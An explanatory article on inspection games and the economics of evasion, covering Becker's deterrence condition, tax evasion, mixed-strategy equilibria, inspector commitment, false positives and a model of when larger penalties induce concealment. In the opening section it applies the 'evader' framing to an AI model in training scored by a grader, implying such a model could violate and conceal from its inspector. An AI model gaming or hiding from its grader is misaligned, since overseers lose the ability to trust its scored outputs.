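# Inspection games and the economics of evasion under imperfect auditing

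## Complying, violating and concealing: the choice an inspected party faces

The economics of evasion studies how people and organisations respond to rules when the authority enforcing them cannot see everything they do. Economists of crime and taxation treat a violation as a gamble that brings a gain unless it is detected and penalised. Game theorists also model the authority's choice of when and how hard to look, and call the result an inspection game. Both approaches apply to tax returns, factory emissions, company accounts and workplace safety. The same terms also fit an AI model in training, whose outputs a grader scores.

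An *inspector* is anyone who checks conduct and can impose a penalty. It is standard to group regulators, tax auditors, police and prosecutors together, and *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) does so because they all detect and sanction violators. An *evader* is any person, firm or trained system under inspection, including one that complies.

*True conduct* is what the evader did, whether or not anyone can observe it. The inspector instead observes a *signal*, such as a report, a meter reading or an output, which the evader often produces. *Audits as Signals* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser) describes a common arrangement in which an agency requires polluters or employers to report on themselves, audits some of the reports and penalises those who under-report. How closely the signal tracks true conduct therefore matters as much as how often the inspector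 checks it.

The evader can comply, violate openly, or violate and conceal. If it violates openly, it takes the gain and does nothing to alter the signal. *Concealment* is effort that lowers the chance of detection without changing the violation, and the *concealment cost* is what the evader gives up to lower that chance by a given amount.

### From inspection to detection

A violation leads to a penalty only if an inspection takes place and the inspection finds the violation. Write q for the *inspection frequency*, the chance that the inspector checks a given act, and d for the *detection rate*, the chance that a check finds a violation that is there. The *detection probability* is their product:

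p = q × d

Tax lawyers reason the same way. In *Certainty & Severity of Sanctions*, Raskolnikov and Dari Mattiacci (2021) imagine a property developer who wants the US tax authority to treat his profits as capital gains. He multiplies the possible sanction by the chance of an audit and by a second factor representing the audit's outcome.

Doubling q has the same effect on p as doubling d, but the inspector has to spend on different things. More frequent inspection requires more visits, while a higher detection rate requires longer visits, better instruments or better-trained staff. Rablen (2012), in *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness*, modelled a revenue-maximising tax authority that takes the fine rate as given and can trade audit frequency against effectiveness. In this model, the mix that maximises revenue does not maximise voluntary compliance, and compliance can either rise or fall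 as the authority's budget grows.

### Becker's condition

Most of this literature starts from Becker (1968), which proposed analysing crime with the ordinary theory of choice. In this account, a person offends if the expected utility of the offence exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders can have the same motives as other people and differ only in the benefits and costs they face.

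For an evader who is *risk-neutral*, meaning that only average outcomes matter to it, the condition is short. Let g be the gain from violating and F the size of the penalty. Open violation brings g − pF on average, where pF is the *expected penalty*, and compliance brings nothing. The evader complies when

pF > g

A plant can save 30 by breaking an emissions limit. The inspector always visits, so q = 1, and each visit uncovers the breach half the time, so d = 0.5 and p = 0.5. With a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 50, which exceeds the saving, so the plant complies. *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) gives an example in which violating is cheaper. A parking space costs 3 euros, the fine for not paying is 20 euros, and wardens notice one unpaid stay in ten. The expected fine of 2 euros is less than the parking fee,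 so a risk-neutral driver does not pay.

Inspections can also go wrong against the innocent. The *false positive rate*, written a here, is the chance that an inspection flags a party that complied. A complying plant then expects to lose qaF, and the condition for compliance becomes

q(d − a)F > g

Deterrence depends on the gap between the rate at which violators are flagged and the false positive rate. If the inspector wrongly flags a quarter of clean plants, the gap falls to 0.25 and the effective deterrent falls to 25. This is less than the 30 the plant gains by violating, so the plant now does better to violate, even though p and F have not changed. The plant example assumes a false positive rate of zero unless stated otherwise.

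### The argument for large penalties and rare inspections

Becker's condition depends only on the product of p and F. The inspector could visit the plant one time in ten, which lowers p to 0.05, and raise the penalty to 1,000. The expected penalty would still be 50, so the plant would still comply, and the inspector would avoid nine visits out of ten.

Becker set this out as a problem of minimising a social loss:

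L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpFO

O is the number of offences, D the net harm they cause, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and b the cost to society of each unit of punishment. If offenders respond only to pF, then lowering p and raising F in proportion reduces C and leaves O, D and the last term unchanged. The loss keeps falling as p approaches zero. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly but caught few offenders. Police and courts cost money, while harsher sentences had no obvious drawback. The conclusion depends on five premises, several of which Becker doubted.

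The premise that **penalties cost nothing to impose** is roughly true of fines, which move money from the offender to the public, so b is about zero. Prison takes guards, buildings and the prisoner's own time, so b is greater than one. The premise matters little if offenders are risk-neutral, because a penalty ten times larger then falls on a tenth as many of them, and the total bpFO stays the same even when b is high. If offenders are not risk-neutral, the cost of punishment does matter, and in Becker's general analysis a higher b then favours smaller penalties and more detection. Severe penalties can also make enforcement more expensive, because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, which raises the cost of holding p steady as F grows.

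A higher fine can replace frequent inspections only if evaders can pay it. If the plant owns only 400, a penalty of 1,000 is effectively a penalty of 400. At p = 0.05 the expected penalty is 20, and the plant violates, whereas the original penalty of 100 with constant visits would have made it comply. Becker accepted that fines fail where the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and he cited a study in which about half of those convicted of misdemeanours could not pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1991) showed in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below the wealth of most.

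Risk-neutral evaders would treat the plant's two regimes alike because the average penalty is the same, but the standard deviation is 50 when the penalty is 100 and about 218 when it is 1,000. The expected utility of an offence is pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the offender's income including the gain. A one per cent rise in p lowers this in proportion to U(Y) − U(Y − F), the utility lost to the penalty. A one per cent rise in F lowers it in proportion to F times the marginal utility at Y − F. A risk-averse person loses more utility from the last unit of a penalty than from the average unit, so raising F deters more than raising p, and rare, heavy penalties work even better than they do against risk-neutral evaders. But they also impose more risk on people who still offend, and economists who count that burden as a social cost find that the best fine may be well below the maximum. For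 people who like risk, raising p deters more than raising F, so replacing frequent, light penalties with rare, heavy ones weakens deterrence, and the inspector should keep p well above zero.

Becker's condition assumes that the inspector announces p in advance and keeps to it. That takes *commitment*, the ability to bind oneself to an inspection rule. If all plants comply, an inspector without commitment would rather save the cost of the visit, so p comes to depend on how much violation the inspector expects, as it does in inspection games. Harsher penalties can then weaken deterrence. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses a case in which the enforcer cannot set detection and fines independently. A heavier fine reduces offending at any given intensity of monitoring, but it also shrinks the range of intensities that the enforcer can put into practice, and this second effect may be the larger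 one.

Evaders can lower p, the chance of conviction, as Becker noticed. Well-paid offenders who face prison have reason to spend more on planning, lawyers, appeals and even bribes to do so. The incentive grows with the penalty. Cutting p by one percentage point is worth 1 to the plant when F is 100, and 10 when F is 1,000. If hiding costs little enough, a regime of rare visits and heavy fines makes it worthwhile for the plant to pay for concealment.

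### The tax version

Allingham and Sandmo applied the gamble to income tax in 1972. *An Evasive Topic* starts its review of theories of the hidden economy from their model. A risk-averse taxpayer chooses how much income to declare, pays tax at rate t on that part, and pays a higher rate s on any undeclared income an audit finds. Hiding the first unit of income is worthwhile if ps < t, which is Becker's condition per unit of income, but how much the taxpayer hides depends on their attitude to risk. With t = 0.3, s = 0.6 and p = 0.4, a risk-neutral taxpayer hides everything. One with logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion, and an income of 100 hides about 47, because each further unit hidden adds to the risk. In this model the false declaration is itself the violation, and concealment in the strict sense would be a further act, such as producing a false invoice to make the declaration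 harder to disprove.

### Certainty against severity in the field

If p and F were interchangeable, a ten per cent rise in either would reduce violations equally. Field studies mostly point to a stronger effect of p. Entorf reports a summary of 20 cross-sectional studies in which the median elasticity of crime with respect to the probability of punishment was about −0.7, meaning that a one per cent rise in the probability went with a 0.7 per cent fall in crime. The median for severity was about −0.4. Both figures are uncertain because crime rates also influence how much a society spends on police and how heavily it punishes, and many early studies did not separate this influence from the effect of punishment on crime.

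The most influential reading of the newer evidence is the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review. He restates and sharpens his conclusion in a later chapter, *Deterrence*, where he points out that the certainty of punishment is a chain of probabilities: apprehension, then prosecution, then conviction, then sanction. The evidence that certainty deters concerns almost only apprehension, so he concludes that certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than severity of punishment.

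On severity, Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment. In Florida, offending did not fall detectably at age 18, when adult courts and their heavier sentences take over. Young men surveyed in the United States expected a higher chance of jail for car theft once they reached the age of majority, by 5.2 percentage points on average, but their self-reported offending showed no convincing change. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened a sentence of 25 years or more for a third serious felony, lowered arrest rates among people with two strikes by about 20 per cent. A randomised trial on unpaid court fines found that the imminent threat of a short time in jail greatly increased payment. Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns, so that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little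 but imposing a short sentence in place of none can achieve a lot. This does not justify trivial penalties, and it does not establish what happens when a regulator raises a small fine to a moderate one.

The best evidence on how the certainty of being caught affects crime comes from sudden changes in policing that were unrelated to crime. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible patrols, changed less. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at high-crime spots cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin attributes most of this effect to police acting as sentinels, whose presence prevents offences. He found only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others, which weakens the case for applying the result to tax audits or emissions checks, since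 these usually take place after the offence.

Some evidence concerns violations closer to those inspectors handle. Entorf describes a meta-analysis of 700 studies that covered the certainty and severity of punishment together. Speeding, tax evasion and fraud were among the offences that best fitted the deterrence hypothesis, with median t-values (a measure of statistical strength, not of size) between −2.0 and −2.2. For manslaughter and drug dealing, the median was zero. People probably weigh the consequences more when filing a tax return than when killing someone. But hidden fraud may never enter the statistics, so recorded fraud can fall because people hide it better as well as because they commit less of it.

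Why p should matter more than F is less settled. Becker inferred, as his model allows, that offenders on balance like risk. Nagin's explanation fits firms at least as well. He argues that arrest itself brings censure and loss of standing, whatever sentence follows. Suppose detection also causes the evader a loss S, such as lost customers, that does not depend on the formal penalty. The condition becomes p(F + S) > g, so a one per cent rise in p increases the whole expected loss by one per cent, while a one per cent rise in F increases only the part due to F. If this were the only reason for the gap between −0.7 and −0.4, S would be about three quarters of F, though that figure is rough at best because the two medians come from different sets of estimates.

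### What counts as concealment

An evader can lower its expected penalty in ways that are not concealment, and an inspector who confuses them will choose the wrong remedy.

Lawful avoidance means changing actual conduct so that no violation remains. The developer in Raskolnikov and Dari Mattiacci's example can give up some profit and sell his land undeveloped to qualify for the lower tax. There is some legal doubt about his position, and an audit might go against him, but he has hidden nothing. A plant that switches to a cleaner fuel also avoids lawfully, as does one that switches to a pollutant the rules do not cover, even if the regulator dislikes the switch. Only a change in the rule will alter the second plant's behaviour, because more inspections would find no violation.

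Moving a violation to a place or time that the inspector does not check leaves true conduct as bad as before. For example, a plant might run its filters on weekdays and turn them off on Sundays. An inspector who came on a Sunday would see the emissions, so the remedy is to spread inspections more widely, which is a change in q. Nagin cites a review of nine evaluations of concentrated police patrols that found no material displacement of crime to the surrounding area, and in some cases crime fell there too. But a firm with several sites and control over its own hours can probably move a violation more easily than a street drug market can relocate.

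A party that conceals continues the violation and corrupts the signal the inspector relies on. For example, a plant still emits on the day of the visit but dilutes the sample or recalibrates the meter. Extra visits of the same kind help less here, because concealment lowers d, the chance that a visit finds a violation. To restore d, the inspector needs a signal that the plant cannot easily alter.

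## Inspection games: how often to inspect and how often to violate

Becker's condition assumes that the detection probability is fixed before the evader decides. In an inspection game, the inspector also makes a choice, and each side tries to anticipate the other. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, traces the first serious work on these games to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of treaty verification. Later authors applied the same games to tax evasion, fare-dodging and pollution.

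### The two-by-two game

The plant saves 30 by breaking its emissions limit, the detection rate is 0.5, and the penalty is 100. Each visit costs the inspector k = 10. An undetected violation costs the inspector, or the public it acts for, 80. Catching it avoids that loss, so the inspector's benefit is B = 80. Both sides choose at the same time. Each cell gives the plant's average payoff first and the inspector's second.

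| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Plant complies | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Plant violates | −20, −50 | 30, −80 |

A plant that violates and is inspected gains 30 and, half the time, pays 100, so its expected payoff is −20. The inspector pays 10 for the visit and still loses 80 half the time, so its expected payoff is −50.

When dF > g and dB > k, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the plant complies, the inspector does better to stay away, but if the inspector stays away, the plant does better to violate. If the plant violates, the inspector does better to visit, but if the inspector visits, the plant does better to comply. If dF is less than g, the plant violates even when it expects a visit. If dB is less than k, the expected benefit of catching a violation is less than the cost of inspecting, so the inspector never visits and the plant always violates.

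### The mixed equilibrium

The solution is for both sides to be unpredictable. In a *mixed equilibrium*, each side randomises, and neither gains by changing its own probabilities. A player will randomise only if its two options are equally good on average, so each side's probability must make the other side indifferent between its options.

The plant is indifferent when the expected penalty equals its gain, qdF = g. The inspector is indifferent when the expected benefit of a visit equals its cost. If v is the violation rate, that means vdB = k. Hence

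q = g/(dF) and v = k/(dB)

With the plant's numbers, q = 30/50 = 60 per cent and v = 10/40 = 25 per cent. Out of 1,000 occasions, the plant violates on 250. The inspector visits on 150 of those and finds 75 violations, while 175 go undetected. The inspector also makes 450 visits when the plant is complying. The plant is no better off than if it had always complied. The inspector loses 20 per occasion on average, 6 from visits and 14 from undetected harm.

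Few plant managers decide at random whether to violate, but the result holds even if each makes a definite choice. Suppose the inspector faces many plants whose gains from violating range evenly from 0 to 40. At an inspection frequency of 60 per cent, the plants that would gain more than 30 violate and the rest comply. A quarter of all plants therefore violate, which is the rate at which inspection is just worth its cost.

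### The paradox of penalties

The penalty F appears only in the formula for inspection, so doubling it to 200 halves the inspection frequency to 30 per cent but leaves the violation rate at 25 per cent. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, concluded more generally that changing penalties affects how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate. He called the opposite assumption the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a thinking opponent like the weather on an uninhabited island.

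The heavier penalty leaves the inspector's total cost unchanged at 20 per occasion. Spending on visits falls from 6 to 3, but the inspector catches half as many violations, and the loss from undetected ones rises from 14 to 17.

A higher detection rate reduces violation. If d rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the violation rate falls to 10/64, or about 16 per cent, the inspector's loss falls from 20 to 12.5, and the inspection frequency falls to 37.5 per cent. In Becker's condition, q and d were interchangeable because only their product mattered. Here the game determines q, so spending money on better instruments or cheaper visits lowers violation, while a larger gain from violating leads to more visits without increasing violations.

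One limit on the paradox is that the penalty must already be large enough to deter a plant that is sure of a visit. At F = 50, dF is 25, less than the gain of 30, so the plant always violates. Raising the penalty from 50 to 100 cuts the violation rate from 100 per cent to 25 per cent, but raising it again to 200 does not lower it further. A regulator moving from trivial fines to moderate ones may therefore reduce violations a great deal.

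The paradox also requires that B not depend on F, which fails when the inspector keeps the fine. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a game in which an inspector who catches an offender collects the fine and prevents the offender's profit. In the notation used here, the violation rate is k/(d(g + F)), so a larger fine reduces violation.

In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, the operator should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. Income from fines should then just cover the cost of checking. Avenhaus reports that Munich's checking rate roughly fitted the formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes the shortfall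 to habitual fare-dodgers, who often recognise the inspectors before a check, and to inspectors taking too little account of differences in when and how often people travel. If habitual fare-dodgers can recognise inspectors, the passengers who violate most are less likely to be caught.

A further objection is that the game should be treated as repeated, since police and offenders meet again and again. Bianco argued this in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), a published exchange over the 1989 article. Suppose that the inspector visits every time, and that the plant complies as long as it has never seen the inspector skip a visit. After one missed visit, both return to the mixed equilibrium for good. Skipping saves the inspector 10 today but raises its loss from 10 to 20 on every later occasion. If the inspector values each occasion at least half as much as the one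 before, it will keep visiting and the plant will not violate.

This narrows the cases to which Tsebelis's result applies, but does not refute it. If both sides know when their dealings will end, the inspector has no reason to protect its record on the last occasion, so they play the mixed equilibrium then. The same reasoning applies to the occasion before, and so on back to the start. The arrangement also fails if plants cannot see whether the inspector has kept up its visits, or if officials move to new posts before the benefits arrive. The one-shot game fits an anonymous traveller on a train fairly well, but rather badly fits a refinery that has dealt with the same agency for twenty years.

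### Committing to an inspection frequency

If the inspector commits in advance to visiting 61 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 30.5, slightly more than the plant saves by violating, so the plant complies. The inspector pays 6.1 per occasion for visits and suffers no harm, whereas before it lost 20. The inspection frequency hardly changes, but the inspector is now bound to visit, so a violation rate of 25 per cent is no longer needed to make visits worth paying for.

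Game theorists call this arrangement *inspector leadership*. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2016) attributes the idea to Maschler, who noted in 1966 that an inspector can secure nearly the full benefit by announcing an inspection frequency just above the point of indifference. The inspector is the natural leader because a party with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce a plan to violate. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) include leadership among the main concepts in their survey of the field, *Inspection games*.

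When the inspector can commit to an inspection rate, penalties have their usual effect again. Doubling F lets the inspector announce a rate slightly over 30 per cent instead of 60, and the plant still complies, so the cost of enforcement halves.

Once every plant complies, the inspector is again tempted to skip visits. To prevent this, von Stengel suggests a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose probabilities others can verify and whose result the inspector must follow. A statute or published audit rule can bind an inspector in a similar way, and tax authorities have reason to bind themselves like this.

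The inspector must also want compliance. An agency that receives 80 for each catch and does not bear the harm from violations would use its power of commitment to keep violations going. If it announces an inspection rate just under 60 per cent, the plant always violates and the agency earns 18 per occasion. If it announces a rate just over 60 per cent, the plant complies and the agency pays 6.

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, compare announced and unannounced auditing of companies that must remove personal data from trained AI models. An auditor runs a series of statistical tests on the model and fines the company if any test fails. The company decides how thoroughly to remove the data, knowing that thorough removal makes the model less accurate. Lin and colleagues prove that announcing the intensity of inspection is more cost-effective for the auditor than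 keeping it secret, because the announcement works as a commitment. In their simulations, announced auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 per cent over an existing benchmark. This percentage depends heavily on how close the benchmark payoff is to zero, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

### False positives and falsified data

False positives weaken enforcement on both sides of the game. Suppose that a visit wrongly flags a complying plant 10 per cent of the time, and that each false alarm costs the inspector e = 20 in wasted investigation. The plant is now indifferent when q(d − a)F = g, which raises the inspection frequency from 60 to 75 per cent. The inspector is indifferent when vdB = k + (1 − v)ae, so

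v = (k + ae)/(dB + ae)

and the violation rate rises from 25 per cent to 12/42, or about 29 per cent.

Even if visits cost nothing (k = 0), the formula still gives a violation probability of 2/42, or about 5 per cent. Avenhaus finds a similar result for a state that has signed an arms treaty, in a model with no inspection costs. In that model, a high enough detection rate brings full compliance only if there are no false alarms. If false alarms are possible, an inspector that was sure of compliance would stop verifying to avoid the embarrassment of a false accusation, and the state would then violate.

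His remedy is again leadership, now applied to the test. The inspector always verifies, and it announces in advance how high a false positive rate it will accept. Accepting a higher rate also raises the chance of detecting a violation. The inspector chooses the lowest false positive rate at which the state has no reason to violate, and the state complies.

The inspector's problem is close to ordinary hypothesis testing, where the hypothesis is that the evader complied. The false positive rate is the chance of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true, and the detection rate is the chance of rejecting it when it is false. The difference is that an evader can choose the way of violating that the test is least likely to catch. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir split the problem in two, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues explain. First, for a given false positive rate, the inspector chooses the test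 with the highest detection rate against the evader's best method of hiding. The resulting two rates then go into the larger game, where the evader chooses how often to violate and the inspector chooses which false positive rate to accept.

An inspector's chance of detecting a violation can depend heavily on whether the violator knows the test. Suppose a plant has to get 3 units of excess emissions past two meters, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 unit, and the inspector accepts a false positive rate of 5 per cent. An inspector who tests only the first meter detects the violation 91 per cent of the time if the plant sends all the excess past that meter. A plant that knows the test will send it all past the second meter, and the detection rate drops to 5 per cent, the same as for a plant that complies. An inspector who adds the two readings and tests the total detects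 the violation about 68 per cent of the time, however the plant divides the excess. No other test with the same false positive rate does better against a plant that splits the excess equally, so 68 per cent is the most the inspector can guarantee. At that rate, visiting slightly more than 47 per cent of the time is enough to deter the plant, provided that the inspector can commit to visiting that often.

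### Few inspections over many periods

Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to spread over a year, and the evader can count them. Melvin Dresher analysed this problem for arms control at the RAND Corporation in 1962. In his game the inspector has m inspections to use over n periods, and the evader intends to violate at most once. An inspection in the period of the violation always catches it. The evader's payoff is 1 for an undetected violation and −1 for a detected one, and the inspector's payoff is the opposite.

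Von Stengel solves the case with two periods and one inspection. If the inspector saves its inspection for the second period, it can inspect then for certain, and the evader will comply. If it uses the inspection in the first period, the evader can safely violate in the second. The inspector's payoffs in the first period are therefore:

| | Evader waits | Evader violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | 1 |
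| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

In the solution, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, and the evader violates in that period with probability 1/3. If either side keeps to these probabilities, the inspector's average payoff is −1/3 whichever option the other side picks. Over the whole game, the evader violates successfully with probability 4/9, is caught with probability 1/9, and does not violate with probability 4/9.

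With a single inspection and more periods, the inspector is equally likely to choose any period except the last, which is twice as likely because the penalty here equals the gain. Over twelve months, the probability is 1/13 for each of the first eleven months and 2/13 for December. The evader's expected gain is 11/13, so one inspection a year deters very little at these stakes.

Von Stengel extends the game to evaders who may violate several times for different rewards, such as a state that diverts nuclear material in stages. If the penalty for each detected violation is proportional to the reward it would have brought, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This matters in practice because an inspector usually does not know what happened in the periods it did not check.

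Commitment achieves less when inspections can run out. An evader facing a committed inspector complies while any inspections remain and violates once the inspector has used the last. Suppose the inspector, which prefers compliance to catching a violation, now loses half as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one. In the two-period case, commitment still reduces its expected loss from 2/3 to 1/3.

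### Inspection games in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes the clearest test of the paradox, an experiment at the University of Leipzig. The 196 subjects first earned money in a quiz and then became either inspectees, who could steal from each other, or inspectors. They played 30 rounds in groups of two inspectees and two inspectors, and the computer reshuffled the groups each round. A theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspector gave up 5 points to check one inspectee and received 10 for uncovering a theft. The penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low penalty and others with the high one.

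A check always revealed a theft (d = 1), and the inspector's reward did not depend on the penalty. In the mixed equilibrium, the theft rate is therefore 50 per cent under both penalties, while the inspection frequency falls from 83 per cent (5/6) to 20 per cent (5/25) with the higher penalty.

Inspectors checked less under the higher penalty, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but they cut back much less than the equilibrium required. Theft also fell, which was a second departure from equilibrium. In the statistical model, the higher penalty reduced a given subject's odds of stealing by about two thirds. Under the high penalty, theft is profitable on average only if inspectors check less than 20 per cent of the time. They checked more often than that, so stealing was unprofitable on average and fewer people stole.

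*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same pattern, with the same number of subjects (196) and the same kind of theft game, so the two papers probably should not count as independent confirmations. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people reason imperfectly about their opponents. That fits the data, but students playing for a few euros had at most 15 rounds to adapt to each penalty. A professional inspectorate has years to learn that it can inspect less often, so its behaviour may come closer to the equilibrium.

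### Learning and cycles

The equilibrium formulas do not describe how anyone arrives at the right probabilities. Rauhut examined this with *fictitious play*, a model in which each player responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far, and found that people learn only slowly in inspection games. Kolokoltsov and colleagues consider a large population whose members copy behaviour that seems to be paying off for others. If inspectors adjust in a similar way, the two rates change over time as follows:

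dv/dt = v(1 − v)(g − qdF)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(vdB − k)

When violations are rare, inspectors find little and cut their visits. Once the inspection frequency drops below 60 per cent, violating becomes profitable and spreads. When the violation rate passes 25 per cent, visits become worthwhile again and inspectors increase them, which eventually brings the violation rate back down.

Under these equations the two rates never settle unless they start exactly at the equilibrium. They circle it, because the quantity

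30 ln q + 20 ln(1 − q) + 10 ln v + 30 ln(1 − v)

stays constant along the path, and each of its values below the maximum corresponds to a closed loop around the equilibrium. Over a complete loop, the average inspection frequency is still 60 per cent and the average violation rate still 25 per cent. Other learning rules can spiral inwards, so endless cycling is a property of this particular process, but a lag between the two sides tends to produce swings under many of them.

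These swings can mislead anyone who evaluates a change in penalties too soon. If the regulator doubles F to 200 while the inspection frequency is still 60 per cent, the expected penalty jumps to 60, twice the gain, and violations begin to fall. Inspectors then find less and make fewer visits, and once the inspection frequency drops below 30 per cent, violations rise again, past their old level. A study that ended while violations were falling would find strong deterrence, although the long-run average had not changed. The same delay could explain part of the fall in theft at Leipzig.

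## Concealment cost: when a larger penalty produces hiding

In the models so far, the detection rate depends only on the inspector's methods. But evaders can lower it, for example by diluting a sample, keeping a second set of books or shredding files. A larger penalty makes hiding more valuable to them, so raising the penalty may lead to more hiding rather than more compliance.

### Three regimes

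The model below is an illustration. Its formula is easy to solve, but no data stand behind it. Let e now stand for the amount of concealment the plant buys, at a cost of c per unit. Concealment lowers the detection probability from p0 to

p = p0·exp(−e)

Each unit removes about 63 per cent of whatever probability remains, so the first unit achieves more than the second. The plant's total cost of violating is the expected penalty plus the spending on concealment:

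p0·exp(−e)·F + c·e

One more small step of concealment costs c per unit and saves p0·exp(−e)·F per unit. The plant keeps buying until the two are equal, which gives

e* = ln(p0F/c)

If p0F is less than c, even the first bit of concealment costs more than it saves, so the plant buys none. Otherwise, its total cost of violating is c + c·ln(p0F/c), and it violates if this is less than its gain g.

When c is below g, the plant violates openly while p0F is below c, violates and conceals while p0F is between c and c·exp(g/c − 1), and complies once p0F exceeds that upper limit. The upper limit is the value of p0F at which the total cost of violating and concealing equals g. When c is at least as large as g, the plant never conceals, because concealment lowers its costs only when p0F exceeds c, and at that point violating already costs more than g. Becker's condition then holds unchanged.

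The plant in the running example gains 30 from violating and faces a detection probability of 0.5. Suppose each unit of concealment costs c = 10. At a penalty of 100, the expected penalty without concealment is 50, so Becker's condition predicts compliance. But the plant can buy 1.61 units of concealment for 16.1, which cuts the detection probability to 10 per cent and the expected penalty to 10. Violating then costs 26.1 in total, leaving the plant a net gain of 3.9. The regulator has to raise the penalty to about 148 to obtain compliance.

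| Cost of a unit of concealment | Penalty at which hiding begins | Penalty at which compliance begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,484 |
| 10 | 20 | 148 |
| 15 | 30 | 82 |
| 20 | 40 | 66 |
| 30 or more | never | 60 |

Halving the concealment cost from 10 to 5 makes the penalty needed for compliance ten times as large. If the plant owns only 400, it cannot pay a fine that large.

### Why the penalty loses force

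While the plant conceals, the detection probability is c/F, so the expected penalty is c however large F is. A larger penalty still makes violating more costly, but only because the plant spends more on hiding. With c = 5, doubling the penalty from 100 to 200 adds 3.5 to the cost of violating, compared with 50 if there were no concealment.

More inspection has the same problem as a larger penalty, because the plant's decision depends only on the product p0F. With c = 5 and a penalty of 100, p0F would reach only 100 even if the inspector visited every time and never missed an unconcealed violation, but compliance requires 742.

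Raising the concealment cost c can deter violations more effectively than raising the penalty F. A one per cent rise in F adds one per cent of c to the cost of violating, while a one per cent rise in c adds one per cent of c·e*, where e* is the amount of concealment the plant buys. Raising c therefore has a larger effect than an equal percentage rise in F once the plant buys more than one unit of concealment. In the example with c = 10 and F = 100, making the plant comply requires either a 48 per cent increase in F or a 26 per cent increase in c.

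### More hiding, but no more violators

Heavier penalties cannot cause more violations if each plant chooses only whether to violate and the inspector's behaviour stays the same.

Suppose the penalty rises from 100 to 120. A plant that violates at 120 could have bought the same concealment at 100 and faced a smaller expected penalty. The cheapest way to violate therefore costs less at 100 than at 120, so a plant that complied at 100 will also comply at 120. This holds for any method of concealment. Economists call it an envelope argument. A small rise in the penalty F raises the cost of violating by p times that rise, and the resulting change in concealment has no further effect on that cost because the plant had already chosen the cheapest amount.

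However, a larger penalty can sharply reduce the number of violators the inspector catches. Suppose again that plants' gains are spread evenly from 0 to 40, with p0 = 0.5 and c = 10.

| Penalty | Plants that violate | Detection probability | Plants caught | Each violator's spending on hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 37.5% | 0 |
| 50 | 52% | 20% | 10.4% | 9.2 |
| 100 | 35% | 10% | 3.5% | 16.1 |
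| 200 | 17% | 5% | 0.9% | 23.0 |

When the penalty rises from 50 to 100, the number of violators falls by a third and the number caught falls by two thirds. An agency that measured deterrence by the number caught would overestimate the fall in violators by a factor of two.

The result can change if the inspector also adjusts. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, analyse a game in which offenders choose how much to hide and the enforcement authority chooses how hard to look. A higher penalty gives both sides a reason to do more. But if hiding makes the authority's effort less productive, the authority may cut back, and the number of offenders can then rise. Friehe and Miceli prove that a higher penalty always reduces crime whenever the authority's effort does not fall. They suggest that this mechanism, together with national differences in what citizens think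 is a fair punishment, might explain why some countries have both harsh penalties and high crime. They prove that this combination is possible but do not estimate whether any country is in that position.

The two-by-two inspection game illustrates how much an inspector's response can matter. In that game, a visit cost 10, catching a violation was worth 80, and the plant violated a quarter of the time when the penalty was 100. If the plant could conceal at c = 10 and the inspector always visited, the plant would hide until a visit succeeded only one time in ten. A visit would then be worth 8, less than it costs, so the inspector would visit less often. In equilibrium the inspector visits 80 per cent of the time, a visit finds the violation 12.5 per cent of the time, and the plant always violates. Doubling the penalty to 200 halves the visits and leaves the violation rate at 100 per cent. In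 this case, concealment increases violations because it makes inspection barely worth its cost.

### When the violation itself grows

Many violations vary in size. A plant decides how many tonnes to emit, and a taxpayer decides how much income to leave unreported. A larger penalty lowers the violator's net gain, by the envelope argument, but this does not determine how large a violation they will choose.

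Suppose the plant saves 12w − w² by emitting w tonnes too many. With no penalty, it would emit 6 tonnes too many. With a penalty of F per tonne, it emits until the saving from another tonne, 12 − 2w, equals the expected penalty per tonne, pF. If the regulator raises F slightly and concealment lowers p by a smaller percentage than F rises, pF goes up and the plant emits less. The plant emits more if p falls by a larger percentage than F rises, because pF then goes down.

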